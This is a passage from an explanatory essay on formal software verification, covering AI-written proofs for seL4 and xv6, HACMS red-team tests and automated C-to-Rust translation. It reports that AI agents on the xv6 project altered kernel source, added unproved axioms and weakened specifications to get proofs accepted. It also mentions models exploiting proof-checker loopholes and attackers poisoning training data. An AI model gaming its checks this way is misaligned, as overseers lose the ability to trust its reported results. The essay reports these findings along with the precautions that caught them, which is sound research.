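For a list of numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output, but they don't limit how long sorting takes. A simple version of quicksort, a common sorting method, is slowest when the list is already in order. It then needs about five billion comparisons for 100,000 elements, compared with roughly two million for a shuffled list. An attacker who knows this can keep the server busy by sending it sorted lists.

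IronFleet's specification had a gap of this kind. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code recognised and ignored the copy, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. In a bank, the altered program could carry out the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that, as they understood it, the property they had proved did not include this guarantee. Users who assumed that it did would have relied on an unproved guarantee.

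One of the main theorems about lean-zip is that compressing data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem alone does not guarantee that lean-zip makes data smaller. It also does not cover files that lean-zip did not produce, which are the ones an attacker would send.

### Replies from Pierce and Morrisett

Muehlhauser put this objection to Pierce, who accepted that a proof doesn't remove vulnerabilities that the specification's writers never considered. He would still bet "quite a bit of money" on the verified system, because someone has had to think carefully about what it should do. His example was Unison, a program he helped write that keeps files on two computers in sync. Its specification required every file to be either up to date or untouched after each run. Since a run can end at any moment, e.g. when the network fails, this had to be true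 throughout the run. The programmers therefore prepared each change in a temporary place before moving it into position. Pierce thought it would have been nearly impossible to go back later and find every place that needed this treatment. Verdi's unverified recovery code lacked this kind of precaution and erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost the data.

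Pierce argued that attempting a proof also exposes mistakes in the specification, and the wrong constant in libcrux supports his argument. The code and the specification gave different answers, so nobody could have finished a valid proof that they agreed, and the failed attempt would have revealed the error. This contradicts Symbolic Software's claim that even finished proofs would only have shown that the code matched a wrong specification. The seL4 Foundation also says that its proof work uncovered a number of the problems fixed in version 16.0.0.

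This works only when the program does not match the specification. The first sorting specification is too weak, but the program satisfies it, so the proof succeeds. Fonseca and colleagues therefore propose *negative testing*, in which a tool disables parts of a program and checks that verification fails. If it still succeeds, the specification may have a gap. Engineers can also test the specification on examples with known answers. A single test with *y* = 0 and *d* = 4 would have exposed the wrong constant.

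Defenders can also use the written assumptions that Morrisett valued in a proof to decide where to add other protection. The seL4 proof's assumption about devices is a reason to install an IOMMU, and anyone who relies on Lean programs has a similar reason to fuzz the runtime. Morrisett told Muehlhauser that he would rather not call any system "provably secure". He preferred "certified code", but conceded that "certified" had come to mean that a company had followed a bureaucratic process.

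Muehlhauser also asked Pierce for a gut estimate of how much confidence SAFE's mixture of partial proofs and random testing deserved. Pierce gave 1 to an unverified but well-engineered system that had proved itself in use, and 8 to a fully verified operating system. He put SAFE at perhaps 4, assuming a finished and polished version with proofs about models of its core mechanisms. These numbers are one designer's personal estimates, partly of his own project, and can't be read as relative break-in rates.

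He stopped at 8 because every proof has assumptions that an attacker might break, for instance by heating the processor with a hair dryer. To go higher, a system would need some assurance that breaking an assumption would do only limited damage, which SAFE's compartments were meant to provide.

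## AI systems that write the proofs

Pierce's team wanted to verify SAFE's operating system but had too few people to write the proofs. In 2026, language models began to do much of the work of writing proofs.

### What a proof may cost

A proof pays for itself if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Let *L* be the loss from a serious failure, *p* the probability of that failure without a proof, and *q* the lower probability with one. A proof that costs *C* is worth buying if

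*C* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

seL4's proof took about 20 person-years, or half a person-day for each line of code. If a person-year costs $200,000, *C* is $4 million. A company that stands to lose $20 million would then need the proof to lower the probability of failure by more than 20 percentage points. At a hundredth of the cost, 0.2 points would be enough.

Few programs passed this test at seL4's cost per line. Verifying a million-line program would have taken about 2,300 person-years even if effort grew only in proportion to size, and Heiser thinks it grows faster. Most companies therefore tested their software and accepted the remaining risk.

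### Why nobody has to trust the author

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it, so language models can still be useful in security work even though they often make mistakes and present them with confidence. Necula's proof-carrying code also relied on the fact that a proof can be checked regardless of its source.

Suppose a model gets a task right once in ten attempts. If the task is to write a program and nobody can check the results, ten attempts leave the user with ten programs and no way to pick the correct one. If the task is to prove a theorem, the user can discard every proof the checker rejects. With an independent 10% chance each time, the probability of at least one valid proof in 20 attempts is

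1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Still, a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

The checker confirms that the proof establishes a given statement from given assumptions. People still have to make sure that the statement is the one they need and that the assumptions are acceptable.

### Proposing, checking and repairing

seL4's proofs contain about 20,000 theorems and lemmas, so researchers use them to test proof-writing models. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built a program that works through a proof one step at a time. At each point, Isabelle has a list of goals that remain to be proved, called the proof state. The program repeats this loop:

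1. A language model trained on seL4's proofs reads the proof state and suggests several next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each suggestion and reports the new goals or an error.
3. The program repairs rejected steps. It may keep the lemmas that the model named and combine them with a different proof command, or replace a lemma that does not exist with a similar one that does.
4. Two older tools search for counterexamples to the new goals. Suppose the goal is *a* ≤ *b* and the proof may assume *a* + 1 ≤ *b*. A step that discards the assumption leaves a false goal, since *a* could be 1 and *b* could be 0, so the program abandons that path.
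5. The program ranks the remaining paths by how likely the model considered their steps and continues from the best one.

If the search fails, Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that looks for useful lemmas and calls automatic provers, tries to finish the proof.

Without such a loop, general-purpose models did badly on seL4. He and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, to prove that swapping two capabilities leaves no dangling pointers. A person had proved this in three steps. Both models misused a proof command designed for this kind of work and cited lemmas that don't exist, and both still failed after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle.

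*AutoReal-Prover*, the model in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, receives a theorem with the relevant definitions and lemmas and writes the whole proof at once. Isabelle checks only the finished text. The model has 7 billion parameters, few enough for a company to run it on its own computers. Its developers trained it on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation of what the step achieves.

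AutoReal-Prover proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%). The step-by-step program of He and colleagues proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in another seL4 benchmark. These scores do not show which method is better, because the two sets contain different theorems of different difficulty. In one older seL4 benchmark, nearly 40% of the theorems had one-line proofs. AutoReal-Prover also worked without feedback, while the other program could try many steps and use Sledgehammer.

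Both scores probably overstate how much of a new verification project a model could do alone. People had already stated these theorems, found the invariants and proved many of the supporting lemmas. The seL4 proofs have also been public since 2014, so the underlying models may have been trained on some of the answers, although AutoReal-Prover's developers removed the test theorems from their own training data. He and colleagues also report that experts working with their program had to write 71.1% less of the proof on average, which is the figure closest to practical use.

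### A Unix-like kernel in 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT describe how agents running Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a proof in Rocq to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and runs on eight processor cores. Unlike seL4, it includes a file system and a disk driver. The project had no existing proof to build on and took 102 days from the first idea to the final theorem. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, of which agents wrote 1.27 million and other tools generated the rest.

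The main theorem concerns only what a person at the console can observe. Let *h* be the history of everything the user types and the system prints, including any power failures. For every possible run,

covered(*h*) ⇒ allowed(*h*).

Here covered(*h*) means the user typed only commands the theorem covers, and allowed(*h*) means the output is one the theorem permits. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as an out-of-memory error. The theorem also covers saving text to a file and reading it after a restart. If the user overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem no longer covers the output, but the kernel still maintains its invariants.

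A user can also run an unverified program in a sandbox. The program can print anything, even a fake command prompt, until the next restart. It cannot corrupt the kernel, and it can change only files that were already open when it started.

The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The agents therefore had to prove that GCC's optimisations were correct. One optimisation replaces division by 360 with cheaper operations. GCC shifts the number three places to the right, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies by a constant *M* chosen so that 45*M* leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴. For 720, the shift gives 90, and 90*M* = 2 × 45*M*, which comes out as 2 because a 64-bit processor keeps only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴. This works only for multiples of 360, and the proof shows that the kernel never uses it on anything else.

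### Proving one core at a time

With eight cores, events can happen in far too many orders to examine one by one. The MIT team used *concurrent separation logic*, in which a proof tracks the owner of each piece of memory. Only the owner may read or change it. This ownership exists in the proof and has no effect on the running kernel.

Suppose several cores increment a shared counter, protected by a lock that is 0 when free and 1 when taken. The proof relies on the invariant that either the lock is 0 and holds ownership of the counter, or the lock is 1 and some core may own the counter.

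1. A core writes 1 to the lock and reads the old value in a single indivisible instruction.
2. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock. The first core gains nothing and tries again.
3. If the old value was 0, the core takes ownership of the counter. It can now read the counter, add 1 and store the result without interference.
4. The core must return ownership to the lock before it writes 0 again.

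The proof follows one core through these steps. A general theorem then shows that if every core obeys the ownership rules, the result holds for every order of events. The Binder flaw in Linux came from code that kept using a list after releasing its lock. A proof of this kind would have failed at that point, because the code no longer owned the list.

### Errors the proof exposed

The work uncovered ten errors in the xv6 kernel and one in its text-search program, `grep`. They included the following:

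- When a new program reused the memory of an old one, a processor core could still execute the old program's instructions from its cache.
- One function changed the record of a process's parent while holding the wrong lock. The proof got stuck because ownership of that record belonged to a different lock.
- The kernel relied on a processor feature that the RISC-V specification leaves off by default. The emulator on which people had tested xv6 turns it on, so the tests could not reveal the mistake.
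- `grep` stopped searching without a warning when it reached a line of 1,023 bytes or more.

Another error was in the official Sail model of RISC-V. When the model recorded that a program had used a page, it could restore a memory-map entry that another core had just deleted.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran 77 tests to compare their full hardware model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. They found 35 discrepancies, many of them harmless. But their model of the disk completed requests strictly in order, while the emulated disk sometimes did not, so an early version of the theorem would not have covered all of the emulated disk's behavior. They had to correct the model and then the proof.

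### What people still had to do

The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Most were requests for tasks such as finishing the proof of one function. In the longer ones, the researchers settled design questions, which the agents handled poorly. For example, the agents at first described every file operation in terms of bytes on the disk, and the specifications became too long and fragile to work with. The researchers made them define files and directories as mathematical objects and reason about those instead. The researchers also had to work out which part of the kernel should own which data.

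Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three such attempts. In another case, an agent spent about two days revising its plan for the disk cache without success. Two other agents then reviewed the plan, and after about ten exchanges over a few hours, the first agent completed the proof in about two hours.

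### What the xv6 theorem leaves out

The theorem restricts what xv6 may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that stopped responding would satisfy the theorem. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output, but they have not proved that every program eventually makes progress. They also have not proved non-interference, so one process might still learn another's secrets. The kernel deliberately stops when it runs out of some resources, such as space for records of open files.

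The theorem also assumes that each core's writes reach the other cores in order. RISC-V permits processors that give a weaker guarantee, and the theorem does not apply to them. Users have to trust the rest of the hardware model, Rocq, and the script that converts the kernel's bytes into a Rocq file.

### How the effort compares with seL4's

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
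| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Human effort on the proof | About 20 person-years | Two people over 102 days |
| Lowest level covered | C code | Machine code |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| File system and disk driver | Outside the kernel | In the kernel and the proof |
| Proof that kernel calls finish | Yes | No |

The two researchers spent at most 204 person-days, assuming both worked every day, or 0.03 per line of code, about a sixteenth of seL4's figure. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and rented computers added an unstated amount.

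The factor of sixteen is only a rough guide. The seL4 figure includes nine person-years for tools and libraries, while the MIT team started with a mature logic and a processor model that others had spent years developing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had also worked on verified file systems for a decade, so a less experienced pair would probably have needed much longer. seL4's proof relates every kernel operation to a complete abstract specification, while xv6's main theorem covers a handful of commands. But xv6's proof deals with several cores, interrupts, boot code and a disk that writes directly to memory, all of which seL4's original proof avoided or assumed to be correct. xv6 was also not designed for verification. Even if the true reduction in effort were only fivefold, many more programs would be worth verifying.

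### Signal's encryption code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages and calls in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. According to a Punjabi-language news report by ETV Bharat (2026), DeepMind verified the protocol with a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code. People and models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed each one. The agents then wrote more than six million lines of Lean in four weeks. They also audited the proofs and marked the parts that a person should check again.

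According to DeepMind, the proofs cover the code that runs on users' devices as well as the protocol's design. One goal is to prevent an attacker who briefly gains access to a phone from reading messages sent before the break-in or after the phone has recovered. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said that earlier proofs had dealt with only small parts of the code.

To test whether its method could distinguish good code from bad, DeepMind also put two errors that Signal had already fixed back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This test resembles the negative testing that Fonseca and colleagues proposed. The specifications are therefore strong enough to exclude those two errors, but they might still permit others.

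The proof by Google DeepMind's AI covers Signal's core cryptographic code. It does not rule out a flaw elsewhere in WhatsApp or spyware that reads the screen, so ETV Bharat's headline overstates the result when it says Google's AI has proved that nobody else can read a user's WhatsApp chats. The account of the proof comes from DeepMind itself. As with libcrux, the proof's value depends partly on how faithfully the tools translate the running code into the language of the proof. Signal Shot, a separate project, also aims to verify Signal's code. If the two groups write their specifications independently, comparing them could reveal requirements that one group forgot.

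### Axioms and empty theorems

An agent told to get a proof accepted may look for a shortcut. When xv6 creates a file, it picks an unused record on the disk, and the proof has to show that no other process can be using the same record. One agent could not prove this and changed the kernel's source code so that the proof would succeed. On another attempt, it added an *axiom*, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The original claim was unprovable because another function in the kernel released records too early, an error that the axiom would have hidden if it had stayed.

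The researchers caught both shortcuts with simple precautions. The agents had no permission to change the official copy of xv6, and an automatic check listed every axiom on which the main theorem depended. The finished proof depends on three axioms. One is a standard principle of logic, and the other two come with the processor model. The team also put each function's specification and proof in separate files, because agents had sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier.

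A theorem can be true but useless, and checking its list of axioms will not reveal this. At one stage, xv6's theorem about power failures assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it guaranteed nothing about the files a user had saved. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent to file away the finished projects and it replied that this one was not finished.

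People therefore have to read the final theorem and every definition that gives it meaning. For xv6, these definitions take up 4,627 lines, about 0.4% of what the agents wrote, plus some 21,000 lines for the processor model. Specifications of individual functions need less scrutiny, because mistakes in them usually make the final proof fail. For example, the agents separately verified two ways of printing to the console, and each proof assumed sole control of the same hardware. Rocq rejected the two proofs together, which exposed an error in the kernel.

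### Faults in the checkers

The errors found in Lean's checker in July 2026 matter more when AI systems write the proofs. The xv6 agents made about 500,000 tool calls, and a model that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work has many more chances than a person to find a loophole by accident. A model could also search for one deliberately to deceive its users.

The usual remedy is to run the proof through a second checker written by different people. Two checkers are much less likely to accept a false proof by accident, though a deliberate attack on both is possible, as the Lean case showed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich went further and had an agent translate their whole development from Rocq to Lean. A faulty proof would then have to pass two unrelated systems.

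The translation also revealed a fault in the tool that converts the processor model to Lean. When Sail evaluates "*A* and *B*", it skips *B* if *A* is false. The Lean version evaluated *B* anyway, including any changes *B* made to the processor's state. Valid proofs about that version could therefore have described the wrong machine. But a second proof assistant cannot correct a theorem that states the wrong property, because the translation preserves the theorem's meaning.

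### Keeping a million lines of proof up to date

The xv6 proof is about one exact sequence of bytes, so adding a line of C can move addresses throughout the kernel and break proofs that mention them. No human team would want to repair those proofs by hand after every compilation. The MIT team moved to a new version of the source code 26 times. In the 25 cases with surviving records, an agent needed a median of 35 minutes and two prompts. The slowest update took 12.2 hours because one function gained a new check and its specification had to change too. The 25 updates together used 1.8% of the project's agent time.

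These were mostly small changes to a small kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that changing a specification or an invariant was the slowest part, because many proofs depended on it. They also found that agents were much better at writing new proofs than at reorganising old ones, which the agents tended to return to the previous design. To counter this, the researchers regularly ended an agent's session, had it write down the state of its work, and gave the notes to a new agent. Better organisation also helped. The Lean version is about half as long as the Rocq one, and Lean checks it about five times as fast.

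Nobody has read most of the xv6 proof, so its owners depend on AI agents to maintain it. If the agents became unavailable or too expensive, the theorem would still hold for the existing kernel, but the kernel would be unproved after its next security fix. The owners can reduce this risk by keeping the verified part small and its specifications readable, so that another team or model could write the proof again.

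## Replacing old software whole or piece by piece

Making proofs less work helps mainly with new code, but most of the software people rely on is old, and its programmers never expected to prove anything about it. Engineers disagree about whether such software can become secure without a complete rewrite.

Pierce told Muehlhauser that high assurance is "extremely difficult to retrofit". Before Unison, he built several file synchronisers without a specification and kept finding cases where they seemed to do the wrong thing. Most colleagues he polled said it is basically impossible to make a complex system really secure after it is built. A few suggested exceptions such as SELinux, which adds stricter access rules to Linux. Pierce had heard that it protects web applications well, but it doesn't fix flaws in the kernel itself.

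In his interview with Muehlhauser, Morrisett gave the example of two mail servers, qmail and the older sendmail. Qmail was designed as a secure alternative to sendmail. He knew of one bug in qmail that might threaten security, an integer overflow, and had lost count of those in sendmail. The comparison is slightly unfair to sendmail, because it is larger and does more.

But Morrisett also thought that rewriting everything would take too much work. At the original seL4 team's rate, rewriting the 50 million lines of Windows XP would take more than 12,000 person-years, and proving them correct would take about 115,000. He asked for "pay-as-you-go" tools, with which a little effort gives some assurance and more effort gives a lot more. Static analysers, which look for likely errors in source code without running it, are an example. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes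 one at Facebook called Infer. It checks a proposed change in under ten minutes, and programmers must deal with its findings before the change goes in. To be this fast, it checks only for null-pointer errors and resource leaks.

### Why Fisher wanted a clean slate

DARPA's HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which ended in 2017, tried both approaches on real vehicles. Kathleen Fisher, who started it, gave Muehlhauser two reasons for designing software and proof together. Many of the invariants that make a program correct exist only in its programmer's head, and someone who verifies the program years later has to rediscover them. Programmers can also often write the same function in several ways, and if they know it will be verified, they choose the way that makes the proof easiest. The seL4 team did this when it avoided `goto` and pointers to local variables.

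Both are reasons not to verify old code, but engineers can still keep using it unverified if the rest of the system can survive its failure.

### A quadcopter rebuilt from the ground up

HACMS assumed an attacker who had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about it, including the source code. A red team led by Draper Laboratory played this role. According to Fisher and colleagues, the team had six weeks with each original vehicle and found serious flaws in all of them. The team could connect to a small commercial quadcopter in flight, command it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter itself.

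The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including flight control and radio communication, in Ivory, a new language from the company Galois. Ivory has no pointer arithmetic, its arrays have fixed lengths, and its compiler produces memory-safe C. After 16 months, the quadcopter ran about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and had most of its old functions. The team proved that the software was memory safe, dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually acted on every valid message it received. An attacker could still jam the radio so that no message arrived. The red team spent another six weeks with the full source code and could not break in.

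In the next phase, the researchers deliberately added unverified software. They gave the quadcopter a second computer, the mission computer, which ran seL4. Its camera software and Wi-Fi driver ran on Linux inside a virtual machine. A separate component held the cryptographic keys and was the only one that could pass commands to the flight computer.

This time the red team started with administrator rights inside the Linux virtual machine, as if it had already broken in. It destroyed the camera software, once during a flight, but could not escape from the virtual machine or disturb the flight. The test was useful evidence because seL4's proofs probably did not fully cover this situation. On 32-bit Arm processors like the quadcopter's, the version of seL4 that hosts virtual machines has been proved functionally correct but has no proof of integrity.

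### A helicopter retrofitted in stages

The Unmanned Little Bird is a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that a red team broke into this original software within an hour, through configuration and memory errors in other companies' components.

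Nobody could rebuild the helicopter's software from nothing within the programme, so Boeing's engineers changed it in stages. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the method in a slightly simplified form:

1. The engineers moved the whole mission program, with Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. This adds no security by itself, because an attacker who takes over the virtual machine still controls everything in it.
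2. They split the program between several virtual machines and allowed only narrow channels between them.
3. They replaced the most important virtual machines with small components that need no Linux. They wrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management code in Ivory, and left the camera and Wi-Fi software in a virtual machine.
4. They worked out what an attacker could do from inside each part.

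The network component, for example, was ordinary C. An attacker who controlled it could alter or inject packets, but without the keys could not forge a command that the helicopter would accept. An attacker in the camera's virtual machine could send false data to the mission manager, which checked the data before using it. Because of its particular hardware, the flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without proofs. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

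Working in stages let the engineers fly and test the helicopter along the way. Its first flight tests came 18 months earlier than planned, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. Most of the engineers were not specialists in proof.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board during two attacks. One used an infected USB device in an attempt to spread a virus from the data logger to the other mission software. The other used malicious camera software in an attempt to change the route and take the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Both failed, and the pilot never touched the controls.

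### What the red team still found

Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. The red team's own report is less flattering. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) credits the developers with an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained in the finished systems. It groups them into three kinds:

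- *Weak specifications.* An aircraft could leave its permitted area although it had software to prevent this. A ground vehicle could crash into obstacles because the model of its braking was poor.
- *Communications.* The programme had decided early on not to deal with many aspects of communications security.
- *Misuse of the tools.* Engineers who were not experts sometimes believed that a tool guaranteed more than it did.

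The accounts differ partly because they count different kinds of failure. The red team found no memory corruption and no escape from a compartment in the verified components, the faults the methods were meant to exclude. But an aircraft leaving its permitted area is still a security failure, even if its code meets the specification. Fisher and colleagues report that the software meant to keep the helicopter inside its area had been proved functionally correct, so the wrong specification matters more here than it would in an unproved system, for which nobody would have claimed as much.

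In 2021, DARPA invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking conference to attack the quadcopter. DARPA programme manager Ray Richards told Air & Space Forces Magazine that nobody succeeded. A few days of attacks at a conference are a much weaker test than six weeks of attacks with administrator rights.

### Where a proof protects most

HACMS got most of its protection from a small amount of code. seL4 is tiny compared with the Linux system it confined. After seL4, the most valuable code to verify was the component that authenticated commands, because every remote command had to pass through it. Proving the camera software correct would have taken far more work and added little, since the aircraft could fly without it.

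How much protection compartments give depends on what each component does. If an aircraft needed its camera to avoid buildings, an attacker could make it crash by sending false pictures, and no compartment would prevent that. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the method suits only properties that the division into components can enforce. The method helps less when a property depends on many trusted components or on very large ones. Databases are hard to protect this way because most of their code has to handle the data that an attacker wants.

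The helicopter is evidence for both sides of the dispute. Its engineers kept old software, so a complete rewrite was unnecessary, but the protection came from seL4 and Ivory, which their designers had built from scratch. Work in a later DARPA programme, PROVERS, follows a similar order. Collins Aerospace (2025) first ran its mission software for an unmanned aircraft in a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and planned to apply proof tools in later phases.

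### Translating C into Rust by machine

Compartments limit the damage from an error in old C code but do not remove it. Recompiling the code for CHERI would stop many memory errors but requires new processors. The code could instead be translated into Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors on existing machines. Wallach (2026) considers full rewrites by hand too expensive today but expects a permanent gain in security if the rewriting can be automated well.

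DARPA's TRACTOR programme funds several teams that are trying to translate C into Rust automatically. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of matching the quality and style of code written by a skilled Rust programmer. The c2rust tool already converts C automatically, but it reproduces C's unchecked pointers inside `unsafe` blocks, so the result is hardly safer than the original. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool that rewrites the code in small steps. A language model proposes changes, and conventional program analysis guides and checks them. Galois and its partners are building a separate tool to guarantee correctness.

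Deciding what counts as correct is harder than it may seem. Consider the line that fills the sixteen-byte buffer:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) buf[i] = in[i];
```

A safe Rust version knows the length of `buf` and stops with an error at the 17th byte. The two programs agree for every *n* up to 16 and differ for larger values. A translation that matched the C program on every input would preserve the vulnerability. The sensible requirement is

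rust(*x*) = c(*x*) for every input *x* on which the C program's behaviour is defined,

and on all other inputs the Rust program should do something harmless, such as stopping.

TRACTOR's evaluators at MIT Lincoln Laboratory test this requirement but do not prove it, so a translation could pass every test and still fail on a rare input. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes how they run both programs on the same inputs and compare the programs' printed output, return codes and any changes to files. For a library, they compare the data it returns. Their automatic scoring skips inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour. They think it is unclear how best to treat such inputs, but consider silently changing the result the worst option.

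Libraries cause a further problem because old C programs must still be able to call the translated version, and an interface to C requires some unsafe code. Ideally this code only converts the data and then calls a safe function. Okhravi and colleagues found one translation that included a safe function, but its unsafe interface code did all the work itself and never called that function.

The TRACTOR teams have proposed stronger checks. Sanjit Seshia, who helps lead one of the teams, says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) that proving a translation correct is challenging and must be done module by module.

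By September 2026 the evaluators had published two sets of small test programs and three larger projects. *ORBIT* (2026), which tests a translator on the hardest of 150 public TRACTOR programs, notes that the evaluators' report gives overall failure rates but not which team failed which program. Outsiders therefore can't compare the teams in detail. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) finds that improving one aspect of a translation, such as reducing its unsafe code, often makes another worse. These results come from test programs, so they are little evidence of how well a translated library would hold up after years of use and maintenance.

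### The arithmetic of the Great Refactor

In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry want to start translating important libraries without waiting for much new research. Their proposed non-profit organisation would use AI to move 100 million lines of open-source code to Rust before 2030. It would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers and good tests, and then help their users switch. The budget is about $98 million over five years, or roughly a dollar per line. Only $5 million is for AI services, and most of the rest is for staff.

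Bradley and Sastry expect human review to become the bottleneck, and their budget suggests a severe one. It pays for 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations. If the Rust code is about as long as the C code, each engineer would have to review 1.3 million lines a year, or more than 5,000 every working day. Nobody can read code carefully at that speed, so the project would have to rely on automatic tests, or on machine-written proofs if they become cheap enough.

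They estimate savings of $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at a cost of $4.8 million each, that repairing any vulnerability costs $3,000, and that 70% are memory errors. The average saving per vulnerability is then

0.7 × (0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000) = $18,900.

The $2 billion figure would require the code to contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or one in every 950 lines. Google's historical rate for C and C++ in Android is similar, but maintainers have already removed many flaws from old libraries, so the estimate may be too high. It could also be too low, since one error can be extremely expensive. Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that Heartbleed, a missing bounds check in the encryption library OpenSSL, cost at least $500 million.

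Even a perfect translation would protect only the organisations that install it. Bradley and Sastry also expect attackers to turn to other weaknesses. They mention the serious 2021 flaw in Log4j, a library written in Java, a memory-safe language.

### Why the market undersupplies security

Buyers can rarely judge how secure a product is. Suppose two routers look the same and are advertised with the same promises, but one costs $10 more because its maker replaced the old C code. Most buyers will buy the cheaper one, so the careful maker loses sales. Fisher told Muehlhauser that security is a "cost center", because it only ensures that a product works as it should, while new features bring in profit.

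Sellers also bear only part of the loss when their products fail. The earlier test for buying a proof compared its cost *C* with the total loss *L* multiplied by the fall in the probability of failure, *p* − *q*. A seller who bears only a share *s* of the loss will buy the proof only if

*C* < *s* × (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

If a proof costs $4 million and a failure would cause a $20 million loss, a seller who bears a tenth of that loss can save at most $2 million, and so would refuse the proof even if it turned a certain failure into an impossible one. Fisher and colleagues note that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws, and that verification might become a very good investment if it did.

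Compatibility also favours old designs. People buy computers that run their existing programs, and programmers write for the computers that people already have. A clean-slate machine starts with neither buyers nor programmers, and a company that delays its product to make it secure may lose both to a rival that releases first. A staged retrofit avoids much of this problem because the old programs continue to run.

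Large customers can change these incentives. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would begin to require proofs, and that companies would then use the same skills for products such as pacemakers. The US Congress did not require proofs, but according to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, a defence authorisation act directed the Department of Defense to study tools like those from HACMS.

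### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU. Under the adopted text, manufacturers must:

- design products according to an assessment of their risks, and sell them with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- provide security updates for as long as people can expect to use the product, normally at least five years;
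- check the components they obtain from others, including open-source ones, and tell the maintainers about any vulnerabilities they find;
- warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

The reporting duty took effect in September 2026, and most of the other duties follow in December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

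The Act doesn't require memory-safe languages, capability hardware or proofs. A manufacturer can comply with a product written in C if it manages the risks and patches promptly. But two provisions give some support to the methods in this section. Products must limit the ways an attacker can reach them and reduce the impact of incidents, which compartments can help with. Manufacturers must also provide updates for years, which makes error-prone code more expensive for them. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, though, so buyers will often still have to rely on the seller's claims about security.

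A separate EU directive directly makes sellers bear more of the loss. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can therefore be liable for injuries, property damage and loss of personal data caused by a defect, even if it was not negligent. The directive does not cover a company's lost profits, which are a large part of the damage from many attacks.

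American policy is more specific about methods but less binding. Okhravi and colleagues cite a 2024 White House report and 2025 guidance from two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, which encourage companies to use memory-safe languages but don't require it. Bradley and Sastry want federal purchasing guidelines to favour memory-safe software, which would give sellers a reason to supply it without a law requiring all of them to.

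## Protecting the computers that run advanced AI

A company that develops advanced AI has a stronger reason to pay for security than a router maker, which bears little of the loss when its product fails. The AI company would lose its lead over competitors if a thief copied its best model. Much of the harm could still fall on outsiders, such as the victims of criminals who use the stolen copy.

Developers have three things to protect on these computers:

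- *Model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only to run the copy.
- *Outside systems.* An AI *agent* is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It may use these tools to reach computers it has no permission to use.
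- *The integrity of training, logs and monitoring.* An attacker who can alter the training data may be able to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, and one who can edit the logs can conceal the intrusion.

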